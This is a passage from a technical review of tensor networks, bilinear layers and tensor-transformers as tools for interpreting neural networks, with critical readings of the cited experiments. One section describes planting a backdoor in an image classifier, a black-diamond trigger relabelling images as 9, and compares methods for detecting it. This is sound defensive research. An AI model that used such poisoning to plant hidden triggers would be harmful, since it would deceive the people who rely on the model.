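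They conclude that chains and trees are unsuitable for long texts. This is plausible, but the exponent alone doesn't determine how large a bond a 200-word passage needs, because that depends on the absolute amount of mutual information. The mutual information must also eventually grow more slowly if the dependence comes mainly from a shared topic. For example, if the two halves of a text were independent once we knew which of 100 topics it belonged to, they could share at most ln 100 nats, however long they were.

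### Measurements on images

Convy and colleagues measured the mutual information between a central square of pixels and its surroundings. They used 70,000 MNIST images and 700,000 photographs from the Tiny Images collection, converted to greyscale and cropped to 28 × 28 pixels. To make examples in which the two regions were independent, they combined the centre of one image with the surroundings of another. They trained a neural network to distinguish these from real images and calculated the mutual information from its outputs, averaging over 20 runs.

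For the photographs, the estimate rose roughly linearly with the square's width up to about 18 pixels, as an area law predicts, but it varied a lot between runs. The MNIST curve bent from the start and did not clearly fit any law.

The absolute values are much less reliable than the shapes. When Convy and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known mutual information, it often gave values that were too low, and with 70,000 samples it sometimes missed weak correlations. They also fitted a Gaussian distribution, whose mutual information can be calculated exactly, to each image dataset. A Gaussian captures only pairwise dependence, yet it gave values about five times as high as the method's. With the Gaussian fit, the photographs followed an area law closely, as did MNIST for squares up to about 15 pixels wide.

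More data would not easily solve the problem, because for an important class of estimators the estimate cannot exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of samples. Convy and colleagues calculate that such an estimator would need about 10⁸ images to match the Gaussian value for MNIST and 10²¹ for the photographs.

They take the area law as a reason to use two-dimensional grids or, because grids are hard to contract exactly, trees that merge four blocks at a time. However, a central square is a weak test for a row-by-row chain. The figure of 10²¹ images corresponds to about 48 nats. A square 25 pixels wide cuts the chain at 50 bonds, so each bond needs to carry only about one nat, which a bond dimension of 3 allows. If the top and bottom halves of the image shared 48 nats, a single bond would have to carry them all, which would require a bond dimension of about 10²¹.

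Lu and colleagues measured the mutual information between the top and bottom of an image, using three estimators. They shifted the images at random so that blank margins would distort the results less. On MNIST, the mutual information levelled off as the cut moved towards the middle, as an area law predicts. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 it kept rising, which suggests that even a grid-shaped network may need larger bonds as images grow. They had to rescale some of the estimates to compare them, so the results are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its height.

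### A classifier without long-range entanglement

If tensor networks work because of entanglement between distant parts of an image, they should perform much worse without it. Martyn, Vidal and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Entanglement and tensor networks for supervised image classification*.

They began by adding up the feature tensors of all the training images for each digit, which is Ran and Su's "lazy-learning" construction applied to one class at a time. This sum classifies images reasonably well, so they guessed that the trained chain of Stoudenmire and Schwab might approximate it.

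To test the guess, Martyn and colleagues computed the singular values of the sum for images of the digit 3, with each image cut into top and bottom halves. With up to 1,280 images, the singular values were nearly all the same size, so an accurate chain would need a bond dimension about equal to the number of images. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, while Stoudenmire and Schwab's largest bond dimension was 120. If 1,280 images gave equal singular values, keeping 120 of them would preserve only 9 per cent of the squared weight. Stoudenmire and Schwab used smaller images, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is wide enough to conclude that their chain learned something very different from this sum.

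The large entropy of the sum also reveals little about handwriting. Convy and colleagues point out that the feature tensors of any two images are almost perpendicular when there are many pixels. The sum of N such tensors therefore has an entropy of about ln N, almost regardless of what the images show.

Martyn and colleagues then trained classifiers in which the weight tensor for each label is a product of separate tensors, one for each block of n × n pixels, so the entropy between different blocks is exactly zero. Inside each block, they used a small grid of tensors with bond dimension 2.

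| Block size | MNIST, training | MNIST, test | Fashion-MNIST, training | Fashion-MNIST, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 93.1% | 91.1% | 88.1% | 84.2% |
| 2 × 2 | 99.97% | 94.7% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| 3 × 3 | 99.9% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 86.9% |
| 4 × 4 | 99.98% | 95.4% | 94.9% | 87.3% |

With 2 × 2 blocks, the model overfitted, fitting almost every MNIST training image although it has at most 196 × 16 × 10 = 31,360 independent weights. Replacing the grids with short chains reduced the overfitting. The best version, with 4 × 4 blocks and a bond dimension of 6, reached 96.2 per cent on the test images, still well below the 99.0 per cent of Stoudenmire and Schwab's chain. On Fashion-MNIST, the best block model was less than one point behind the 88 per cent that Martyn and colleagues cite for an earlier chain.

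These models do combine evidence from the whole image. The output for a label is a product over blocks, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per block. The blocks can't interact, so one block's term never depends on what another contains. This makes the classifier unusually easy to explain, because the log-odds between two labels split exactly into one contribution per block.

The experiment is strong evidence that fitting these datasets does not require entanglement across scales, but it does not show whether such entanglement helps a model generalise. The lower test accuracy on MNIST might come from the missing long-range links, but Martyn and colleagues also used a different loss and training algorithm from Stoudenmire and Schwab. They found that adding redundant parameters improved the results, which suggests that better training could raise the accuracy without changing what the model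 can represent. A claim that a tree or MERA classifier succeeds because of its hierarchy needs at least a comparison with a block model of similar size.

### Matching the network to the data

Even if long-range entanglement is often unnecessary, a designer still has to choose the size of each bond. In *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement*, Levine, Yakira and colleagues (2017) address this choice for convolutional arithmetic circuits, which are equivalent to tree tensor networks. The number of channels in a layer corresponds to a bond dimension. They show that, for any division of the inputs into two groups, the number of nonzero singular values of the weight tensor is at most the size of the smallest cut separating the two groups. The size of a cut is the product of the bond dimensions it crosses.

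For example, a binary tree might have eight inputs with two features each, bonds of dimension 3 leaving the pairs, and bonds of dimension 50 leaving the two halves. We can separate the halves by cutting either one bond of dimension 50 or the two pair bonds of one half, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. The smaller number limits how much dependence between the halves the tree can represent, so most of the 50 channels are wasted. If the halves depend strongly on each other, the designer should widen the lower layer first.

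Levine and colleagues prove their result for circuits that multiply values together, but rely on experiments for ordinary networks with ReLU and max pooling. The result helps a designer only if they already know which dependencies the task requires. It also concerns what a network can represent, not what it will learn in training.

In *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023) study a binary tree in which every internal bond has dimension R. They consider only the cuts that separate one branch from the rest. With eight inputs, these include 1–4 against 5–8, and 3–4 against the other six. They prove that if the tree closely approximates a given tensor, the tensor's entropy at each of these cuts cannot be much larger than ln R. With 1,024 inputs and R = 1,000, ln R is 6.9, whereas a random tensor would have an entropy in the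 hundreds at the middle cut. Conversely, they prove that a tree can fit any tensor whose entropies at these cuts are low enough.

An entropy below ln R does not guarantee that a bond of dimension R is large enough. Suppose one squared singular value holds 90 per cent of the total and a million equal ones share the rest. The entropy is 1.7, below ln 10, but a bond of dimension 10 still misses almost 10 per cent of the squared weight.

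Alexander and colleagues show that the lowest error a tree can achieve depends on how well it can fit a particular tensor computed from the data distribution. They conclude that accurate prediction is possible if and only if the data have low entanglement at the tree's branch cuts. Entanglement here is a property of the tensor computed from the data, not the entropy of a trained model's weights or the mutual information between inputs. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find a good solution or that that solution will generalise.

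In experiments by Alexander and colleagues, common convolutional, recurrent and local-attention networks were more accurate on data with lower entanglement. This suggests arranging the inputs so that entropy at the branch cuts is low. An exact search for such an arrangement takes too much computation, so they use correlations between features instead, repeatedly splitting the features into two equal groups with as little correlation between the groups as possible. They report that this rearrangement substantially improved accuracy. It could be especially useful for tables and computer logs.

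The "only if" part of their conclusion needs some care, because the block models of Martyn and colleagues labelled nearly all the MNIST training images correctly without any entanglement between blocks. A classifier only has to give the correct label the highest score, which can be much easier than reproducing a tensor computed from the data.

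## Can a transformer be built as a tensor network?

Replacing the nonlinear functions in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with multiplications turns it into a tensor network. In one test with 500 million parameters, the modified model needed about 4 per cent more training data. Such a model allows some, but not all, of the exact calculations that chain and tree tensor networks allow, and it has no built-in coarse-graining. Researchers have read recognisable patterns directly from the weights of small models, mostly one layer at a time.

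A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

### From a feed-forward layer to a third-order tensor

The feed-forward layers of many recent models multiply two linear functions of the input entry by entry, after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function:

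y = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and P, W and V are matrices. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, suggested using such layers to make models easier to interpret, because a single tensor with three indices describes everything the layer does:

y(k) = Σ B(k,i,j) · x(i) · x(j), with B(k,i,j) = Σₕ P(k,h) · W(h,i) · V(h,j)

This is a tree's merging step written as a sum of products, except that both branches receive the same vector x. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, B has 134 million entries, but with 2,048 hidden units the three matrices store it in 3.1 million numbers.

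For each output, B contains a matrix that gives the weight of every pair of inputs. The simplest interesting case is a unit that computes x₁x₂. Its matrix could be [0 1; 0 0] or [0 0; 1 0], since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal. Averaging the two gives the symmetric matrix [0 ½; ½ 0], which is the same for every way of writing the unit. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and its eigenvectors give

x₁x₂ = ½u² − ½v², with u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

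If both inputs are 1, then u² = 2 and v² = 0, so the output is 1. If only one is 1, then u² and v² are both ½ and cancel. The unit therefore works as an AND gate for inputs of 0 and 1. One eigenvector detects the two inputs together, and the other cancels the response to either input alone.

The two singular values of this matrix are equal, so a singular value decomposition does not determine a unique basis. The eigenvalues differ in sign, so an eigendecomposition does, but only with the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular. Without it, we could also write x₁x₂ = ⅛(x₁ + 2x₂)² − ⅛(x₁ − 2x₂)². The requirement is convenient, but a model's features need not satisfy it.

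A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x. Appending a constant 1 to the input fixes this, because products with the constant supply the missing linear terms.

### Attention without softmax

In ordinary attention, each position i has a query vector qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all linear functions of the vector at that position. The score qᵢ·kⱼ determines how much vⱼ contributes to the output at position i. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to one. Exponentiation and division are not polynomial operations, so a tensor network has to do without them.

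Bilinear attention uses two sets of queries and keys and multiplies their scores:

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

The output at position i is the sum of aᵢⱼvⱼ over the positions j up to i. The weights aᵢⱼ can now be negative and need not add up to one. Each term contains the vector at position i twice and the vector at position j three times, so the output is a polynomial of degree five. A bilinear layer doubles this to ten, and a model with twelve such pairs of layers computes a polynomial of degree up to 10¹², which is too large to write out but easy for the network to evaluate.

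Without softmax, one can also do the sum in a different order. The weight aᵢⱼ is a single dot product between all pairwise products of the two queries and all pairwise products of the two keys. We can therefore sum over the earlier positions once, before any query arrives, and store the result as an array of d³ numbers, where d is the length of a query. As Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, points out, the amount of computation then grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically. With d = 128, his operation counts imply a saving for texts longer than 128² = 16,384 tokens. (He gives the figure as 1,600, which looks like a slip.)

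The stored array is a running sum, like the one the bond carries in the linear model that Novikov and colleagues start training from. Its size also limits how much one attention head can pass on. With d = 128, the array has 2.1 million entries, so the entropy between the earlier text and the current position is at most about 14.6, compared with 4.6 for a chain of bond dimension 100. Adding heads and layers raises this limit.

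Normalisation is harder to replace. Transformers usually divide each vector by its root mean square to keep the numbers in a workable range, and this division is not a polynomial either. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, 2025) divide by an average over many examples. This average is fixed after training, and they multiply it into the neighbouring weights. For a small language model, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (*When Are Two Networks the Same?*, 2026) divide only once, just before the output, by a number computed from the first token. This rescales all the scores in a text equally, so it cannot change which next token the model ranks highest. Riggs kept the usual normalisation, which he says can be treated as part of a tensor network. He also normalised the queries and keys, and acknowledges that this part of his model is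 not a tensor network.

### What carries over from chains, trees and MERA

In a chain or tree, each input enters the network at one place. A bilinear layer uses its input twice, so a stack of L bilinear layers unfolds into a tree with 2ᴸ leaves, each a copy of the whole input, as in Nie's networks.

This copying prevents some of the exact calculations. In a chain, we can sum over the pixels one at a time. If a pixel appears in eight leaves, it must have the same value in all of them, so we can't sum over its values in each leaf separately. Tensor-transformers therefore generally can't efficiently compute exact marginal probabilities or average over missing inputs. The ability to do so was one of the clearest advantages of chains and trees.

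A transformer has no fixed coarse-graining either. Every layer has the same number of positions and vectors of the same length. A position in any layer can draw on any earlier position, so no layer has a scale of its own. There are no block boundaries for disentanglers to act on, and training does not keep the tensors isometric. This freedom may suit text, since Lu and colleagues measured a dependence between passages that grows too fast for small chains and trees to capture. But it also means we can infer much less about what a tensor might represent from its position in the network.

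What remains is that the weights determine a polynomial, and linear algebra can analyse its tensors exactly.

### Reading a layer from its eigenvectors

To find out what makes a classifier predict a 5, we can combine the matrices in B with the output weights for that digit. This gives one symmetric matrix Q with eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors v, and the score for the digit is

xᵀQx = Σ λ · (v·x)²

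Each eigenvector is a pattern. An input that matches the pattern or its negative raises the score if λ is positive and lowers it if λ is negative. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) computed these patterns for image classifiers with a single bilinear layer and displayed them as images.

On MNIST, the leading patterns resemble pen strokes or whole digits. The first two positive patterns for the digit 5 detect its top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect its lower part. On Fashion-MNIST, the patterns respond to edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit are large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by 0.01 per cent. The patterns are also fairly stable across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between the leading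 eigenvectors, where 1 means identical.

Pearce and colleagues found that in models trained without added noise, the eigenvectors gave weight to pixels at the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. They took this as a sign of overfitting and built a mask from those edge pixels alone. Adding the mask to an image caused more misclassifications than adding a randomly shuffled version of the mask. They designed the mask from the weights, without running the model, so this is good evidence that the eigenvectors affect the model's decisions.

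Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The model had to answer "true" if an image was similar to a particular picture of a 1 or to its negative, with black and white swapped. They trained their own bilinear model on this task because their method does not work on the challenge's original network. The model had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector reproduced the hidden picture.

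This task suits a bilinear layer unusually well. If we subtract ½ from every pixel, the negative of a picture is the picture multiplied by −1, so one squared projection detects both. The success confirms that the method finds a rule of this form when there is one, but most rules a network learns won't suit a bilinear layer as well.

For language, Pearce and colleagues trained transformers with bilinear feed-forward layers and ordinary attention. Individual entries of a language model's vectors rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers first needed meaningful output directions, which they took from the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

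In a model with 33 million parameters trained on short, simple stories, one feature makes words such as "good" more likely after a negation. The weights show that it responds only when a negation such as "not" occurs together with features that favour negative words such as "bad". The matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and this pairing of one positive and one negative eigenvalue also appears in the matrix for the product x₁x₂. The two eigenvectors predict the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.76 when it is active. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this example.

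They then checked many features in three models of up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75, again counting only inputs on which the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44 per cent of the variation unexplained. The result also depends on the autoencoder, because the eigenvectors come from the weights alone but the directions they explain are learned from data. Training an autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstructions improved only slightly.

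### Several layers at once

Pearce and colleagues analysed one layer at a time, which can miss how layers interact. The χ-nets of Dooms and colleagues are stacks of bilinear layers that one can analyse as a whole, using an algorithm that extends canonical form to these networks. The trained tensors are not isometries, but the algorithm's first pass, from the input, turns each layer's tensor into one. A second pass, back from the output, finds the singular directions of the whole network at each bond and drops those with small singular values. All copies of a tensor in the unfolded tree are identical, so one calculation per layer is enough.

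They tested this on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs that is harder than MNIST. A network with three bilinear layers and 256 dimensions per layer reached about 85 per cent accuracy, and the algorithm removed about 70 per cent of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. Decomposing each layer separately suggested that the bonds effectively used 83 to 229 dimensions. Analysing the network as a whole lowered this estimate to 2 to 13.

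The analysis also showed that the first two layers are almost linear. About 90 per cent of their weight, measured by squared size, is in products with the constant input. A purely linear model reaches only 23 per cent on SVHN, so the important multiplications must happen mostly in the last layer. Dooms and colleagues traced that layer's eigenvectors back through the first two and obtained recognisable digits. They judged these by eye and did not edit images to test what each pattern responds to. They expect deeper networks with more complicated interactions to be harder to interpret.

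According to the paper's abstract, χ-nets are as accurate as ordinary networks, but in the paper's results they score 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers.

### Autoencoders with quadratic features

Bilinear layers can also help to analyse a model that is not a tensor network. Ordinary sparse autoencoders find single directions, so they can split a curved structure, such as a circle, into many features. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) instead uses features of the form (l·x)(r·x). The sum of such features is another quadratic function, which can describe an ellipse or a hyperbola, whereas the sum of linear features is still linear. For example, (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² measures the squared distance from the origin in a plane, regardless of direction.

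The autoencoder reconstructs all products of pairs of entries of x, rather than x itself. For vectors of length 1,024, that is about a million products per token. Training avoids computing them, because the squared reconstruction error depends only on the features f and a matrix K of overlaps between them:

error = fᵀKf − 2fᵀf + |x|⁴, with K = (LLᵀ) ⊙ (RRᵀ)

The rows of L and R are the vectors l and r of the features.

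Dooms and Gauderis applied this to one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They used the weights to find groups of features that work together, then projected the model's vectors onto the three most important directions of each group. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different uses of "new" formed a triangle. They inspected about 50 groups and showed the most interesting ones, but said that roughly half had some nonlinear structure.

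Finding the directions required only the autoencoder's weights, but recognising that they concern years required looking at text. Dooms and Gauderis left for future work the test of whether changing a vector along such a shape changes the language model's behaviour accordingly. Until that is tested, we know the vectors are arranged in a circle, but not whether the model uses this arrangement.

They can also compare two autoencoders exactly from their weights. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points were more than 99 per cent similar, although this measures the overall reconstruction rather than individual features. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) report that autoencoders built on different assumptions recover the same subspace of the input but with different features. The subspace may therefore be a property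 of the language model, while the individual features partly reflect the choice of autoencoder. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues also report that features combining several squares systematically improve reconstruction, and conclude that multidimensional structures are very common in language models.

One of their arguments for quadratic features is weaker than it looks. They prove that, for a random input of length 1, a squared projection exceeds ½ far less often than an ordinary projection does, by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ in 1,024 dimensions. But the square exceeds ½ only when the projection exceeds about 0.71 in size. If the projection had the same cut-off in both cases, the squared feature would respond twice as often, because it also responds to negative projections.

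### Measuring whether two networks are the same

Suppose we retrain a network and want to know whether it still computes the same function. Comparing outputs on test data misses anything the data do not trigger. Comparing weight matrices is unreliable too, because many different weights give the same function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity, which for two networks f and g is

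E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[|f(x)|²] · E[|g(x)|²])

where E is the average over inputs whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. For polynomials, this average has an exact formula in terms of the weights, so no sampling is necessary. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices A and B,

E[f(x)·g(x)] = 2·tr(AB) + tr(A)·tr(B)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For f = x₁x₂ and g = x₁x₂ + x₁², the formula gives 1. It gives 1 for f with itself and 4 for g with itself, so the similarity is 1/√4 = 0.5. A layer that computes x₁x₂ with one hidden unit and a layer that computes ½u² − ½v² with two have a similarity of exactly 1, although their weight matrices do not even have the same shape.

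For deep networks, the full weight tensor is far too large to build. With twelve bilinear layers it has 4,096 input indices. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead carry a matrix G from layer to layer, much as a chain carries a matrix along when computing Z. G contains the overlap between every internal value of one network and every internal value of the other. It starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it by

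G → P₁[(W₁GW₂ᵀ) ⊙ (V₁GV₂ᵀ) + (W₁GV₂ᵀ) ⊙ (V₁GW₂ᵀ)]P₂ᵀ

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two networks. The trace of the final G is the overlap of the networks. The copies of a layer share the same tensors, so each layer needs only one update, and the computation grows linearly with depth.

This shortcut can give a low similarity to networks that compute the same function, because each update allows for swapping the two inputs of a layer but not for exchanging inputs between different branches of the unfolded tree. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and then squares it, while another computes x₁² and x₂² and then multiplies them. Both output x₁²x₂². In the first layer, however, x₁x₂ has no overlap with x₁² or x₂², so G becomes zero and the networks get a similarity of 0. The update also omits the tr(A)·tr(B) terms, so it is not exactly the Gaussian average. A similarity of 1 proves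 that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, whatever their depth. A low similarity proves that they differ if they have a single layer, but not if they are deep.

Most of the experiments used a single bilinear layer. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an SVHN classifier, then continued training it with a backdoor. They stamped a small black diamond on 10 per cent of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The model then classified 96 per cent of stamped images as 9, and still classified 81 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. They also measured how clearly each method separates model versions saved before the backdoor from those saved after it. The score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

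| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on stamped images works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detects a change without this knowledge and shows that the output for 9 is involved. However, it needs a trusted earlier version of the model and does not reveal that the trigger is a black diamond.

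Another experiment added digits to the training data one at a time, then removed the 9 and added it back. Tensor similarity on the output for 9 grouped the versions trained with 9s separately from those trained without them. In a third experiment, a model learned to add numbers modulo 113, and tensor similarity showed that it continued to reorganise after reaching perfect accuracy on unseen sums.

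The fourth experiment used a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no feed-forward layers and 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity divided the model's training into distinct phases, while existing measures separated only the earliest versions of the model from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not identify what changed between the phases. Because this model has two layers, some of the apparent changes could be rearrangements that leave the model's function the same.

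The Gaussian inputs are another limitation, because real images and texts don't resemble random numbers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small one-layer models on nine distributions of inputs and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the models' outputs on those inputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which one input was always −10 and could never be the right answer, so many of the weights had no effect on the result. Language models may be closer to this case, because most possible strings of tokens never occur in real text. However, sensitivity to unusual inputs is an advantage for finding backdoors.

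### How much performance does the change cost?

Replacing only the feed-forward layers with bilinear ones reduces performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, the gated layer common in current models, in a transformer of about 30 million parameters. The SwiGLU model reached the same loss with 6 per cent less data, but the difference almost vanished when both models trained for the same time. They also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its gates during 400 million tokens of further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy with the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking.

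Riggs replaced the attention as well. He trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He measured how many batches of data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The type of feed-forward layer made almost no difference, but the fully bilinear model needed about 4 per cent more batches than the standard one.

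He estimates that the true difference lies between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better, for several reasons:

- Bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which made those models about 10 per cent larger. He tried another design with doubled queries and keys as a fairer baseline, but it did so badly that he suspects a bug or poor settings.
- Softmax attention ran much faster because it used optimised code. He assumed equal time per step instead of writing similar code for bilinear attention.
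- In smaller models, the tensor versions did much worse. He thinks this is because he started from code tuned for softmax attention at that size, so it may not mean that they improve with scale.
- He tested only a simple form of tensor attention, and better ones may exist.

The comparison used only four models and one target loss, so the 4 per cent difference could easily change with other settings. The result still makes a very large penalty at this size unlikely. It provides little evidence about models hundreds of times larger, and Riggs did not measure how the gap changes with scale.

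The language models with good performance are also not the ones that allow exact analysis from end to end:

| Language model | Feed-forward layers | Attention | Exact tensor network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, up to 335 million parameters | Bilinear | Softmax | Within each feed-forward layer |
| Riggs, about 500 million | Bilinear | Bilinear | Except for the normalised queries and keys |
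| Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, 2.9 million | None | Bilinear | Yes, apart from one rescaling at the output |

Removing the remaining normalisation from a model like Riggs's could make it harder to train, so his 4 per cent figure may underestimate the penalty for a fully exact model. Riggs doubts that companies would use tensor-transformers for their most capable models if the penalty at scale were as high as 50 per cent. He thinks they are more likely to be used in smaller models for specific tasks, such as driving, where reliability matters more than general ability.

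## Do the same ideas help to interpret ordinary transformers?

The most capable language models will probably keep using ordinary transformers, so it matters whether ideas from tensor networks apply to them. The exact calculations mostly do not carry over. Coarse-graining is more promising, because small transformers trained on artificial languages build up a hierarchy from small scales to large ones. It is unclear whether large models do the same with real text, and the main proposal for using renormalization as an interpretability tool is still a plan.

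### What stands in the way

Softmax and normalisation are the main obstacle to exact computation because they make a transformer's output non-polynomial, so no contraction of fixed tensors can reproduce it. This rules out a canonical form for the whole network and an exact formula for the similarity of two networks, but one can still decompose individual weight matrices.

Attention's connections also depend on the input. A tree tensor network always merges inputs 1 and 2 first, whereas in a transformer a pronoun may draw on the previous word in one sentence and on a name forty words earlier in the next. TensorLens, a method described in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, accounts for this by writing the entire transformer as one tensor with four indices, which maps all the input vectors to all the output vectors. Each text gives a different tensor, which describes only what the model does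 with that text. For 1,000 tokens with vectors of length 4,096, the tensor would have about 17 trillion entries.

Input-dependent connections do not by themselves rule out exact computation. A tensor-transformer is still a polynomial, even though its bilinear attention computes its weights from the input. But input-dependent connections prevent us from knowing in advance which tokens a given vector summarises.

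A transformer also differs from a tree in its residual stream, the set of vectors passed from layer to layer. A transformer reading 1,024 tokens with vectors of length 768 carries 786,432 numbers through every layer. Unlike a tree, it never has to discard information. Layers only add to the stream, so a layer can erase information only by adding the negative of the vector that encodes it.

Finally, no layer has an assigned scale. Physicists can usually order the parts of a system by distance, energy or momentum. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points out that "nearby" has no fixed meaning in a neural network. It could refer to neighbouring tokens, related items in the data, or similar internal vectors.

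| Property of a transformer | Blocks exact computation? | Blocks coarse-graining? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax and normalisation | Yes | No |
| Connections depend on the input | Not by itself | Blocks fixed regions for each vector |
| The residual stream keeps its width | No | Removes the pressure to discard detail |
| No layer has an assigned scale | No | Leaves the scale to be found by experiment |

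So the architecture does not make a transformer coarse-grain its input, but it could still learn to.

### Transformers trained on artificial languages

Researchers can look for learned coarse-graining by training a transformer on text generated from a known hierarchy, such as a context-free grammar. This is a set of rules that each replace a hidden symbol with a sequence of other symbols, much as a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Applying the rules until only visible symbols remain produces a tree with the text at its leaves. Hidden symbols closer to the root cover longer stretches of text, so the researchers know the correct coarse-grained description at every scale.

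Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), trained GPT-style transformers on grammars whose sentences run to hundreds of symbols. The sentences are locally ambiguous, so short stretches alone are not enough to determine the tree. The standard solution is dynamic programming, which works out the possible hidden symbols for short stretches, stores them, and combines them to work out those for longer stretches. The transformers learned to generate correct sentences. Linear probes could recover the hidden symbols from the models' internal vectors, and the attention patterns resembled how dynamic programming passes information along. Depth roughly tracked scale, as symbols closer to the root became recoverable only in later layers.

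Allen-Zhu and Li also found that uniform attention, which uses fixed equal weights instead of computing them from the text, was surprisingly effective. Connections that depend on the input may therefore matter less than expected for this kind of data.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that a transformer can represent such a hierarchy for grammars of fixed depth without recursion. The proof uses attention heads set by hand, so it doesn't show that training would produce them.

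Grammars in general are hard to analyse mathematically. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler kind, the random hierarchy model. Each hidden symbol expands into s symbols of the level below, and there are L levels, so every text has sᴸ symbols. Each hidden symbol has m possible expansions, chosen at random once and then fixed. No two hidden symbols share an expansion, so the text determines the whole tree. With s = 2, L = 4 and m = 4, a text has 16 symbols and takes 15 expansions to produce, so each root symbol can produce 4¹⁵, or about a billion, texts.

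This model is a tree tensor network with non-negative entries. Its bonds carry the hidden symbols, and each merging tensor is a table of the rules. Because no two hidden symbols share an expansion, the columns of the table are perpendicular, and rescaling them turns the table into an isometry. Merging two symbols keeps the hidden symbol above them and discards which of its m expansions occurred. A network that has learned to coarse-grain these texts should therefore respond identically when we replace one expansion of a hidden symbol with another. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks trained to predict the root symbol become insensitive to such swaps. This is stronger evidence of coarse-graining than a successful probe, which can show that a layer contains the coarse description but not that it has dropped the fine detail.

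Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a Theory of How the Structure of Language is Acquired by Deep Neural Networks*, turned to predicting the next symbol. They built the same hierarchy into their data and calculated the correlations between symbols at different distances. These correlations shrink with distance, and a training set of P examples also contains random correlations, typically of about 1/√P. A model can't distinguish real correlations weaker than this from chance. Greenspan and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the size of the training set imposes an effective context window. For instance, if correlations shrink in proportion to 1/distance, doubling the distance over which a model can detect them takes four times as much data.

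In that theory, the amount of training data determines how far up the hierarchy a model can learn. The theory alone does not assign each level to a layer. Cagnetta and Wyart also found the predicted relation between training-set size, context length and loss in Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, which is some evidence that the theory extends to real text. But loss measures behaviour, so the agreement does not show that the models contain a hierarchy.

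A network with the right tree built in should have an advantage on such data, and *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) confirms this. As training data increased, convolutional networks, whose local connections and shared weights match the tree, improved faster than transformers. The test favours convolutional networks because real sentences don't all share one regular tree. Still, it shows that a transformer improves more slowly with data when it has to discover the scales itself.

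In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) made the most direct test of whether layers correspond to scales. They also generated sequences from a tree, but added a filter that removes correlations above a chosen level. Below that level the tree is unchanged. They drew each block at that level independently given the root symbol, so the blocks depend on one another only through the root. Varying the filter level gave them a series of datasets that differ only in how far correlations reach.

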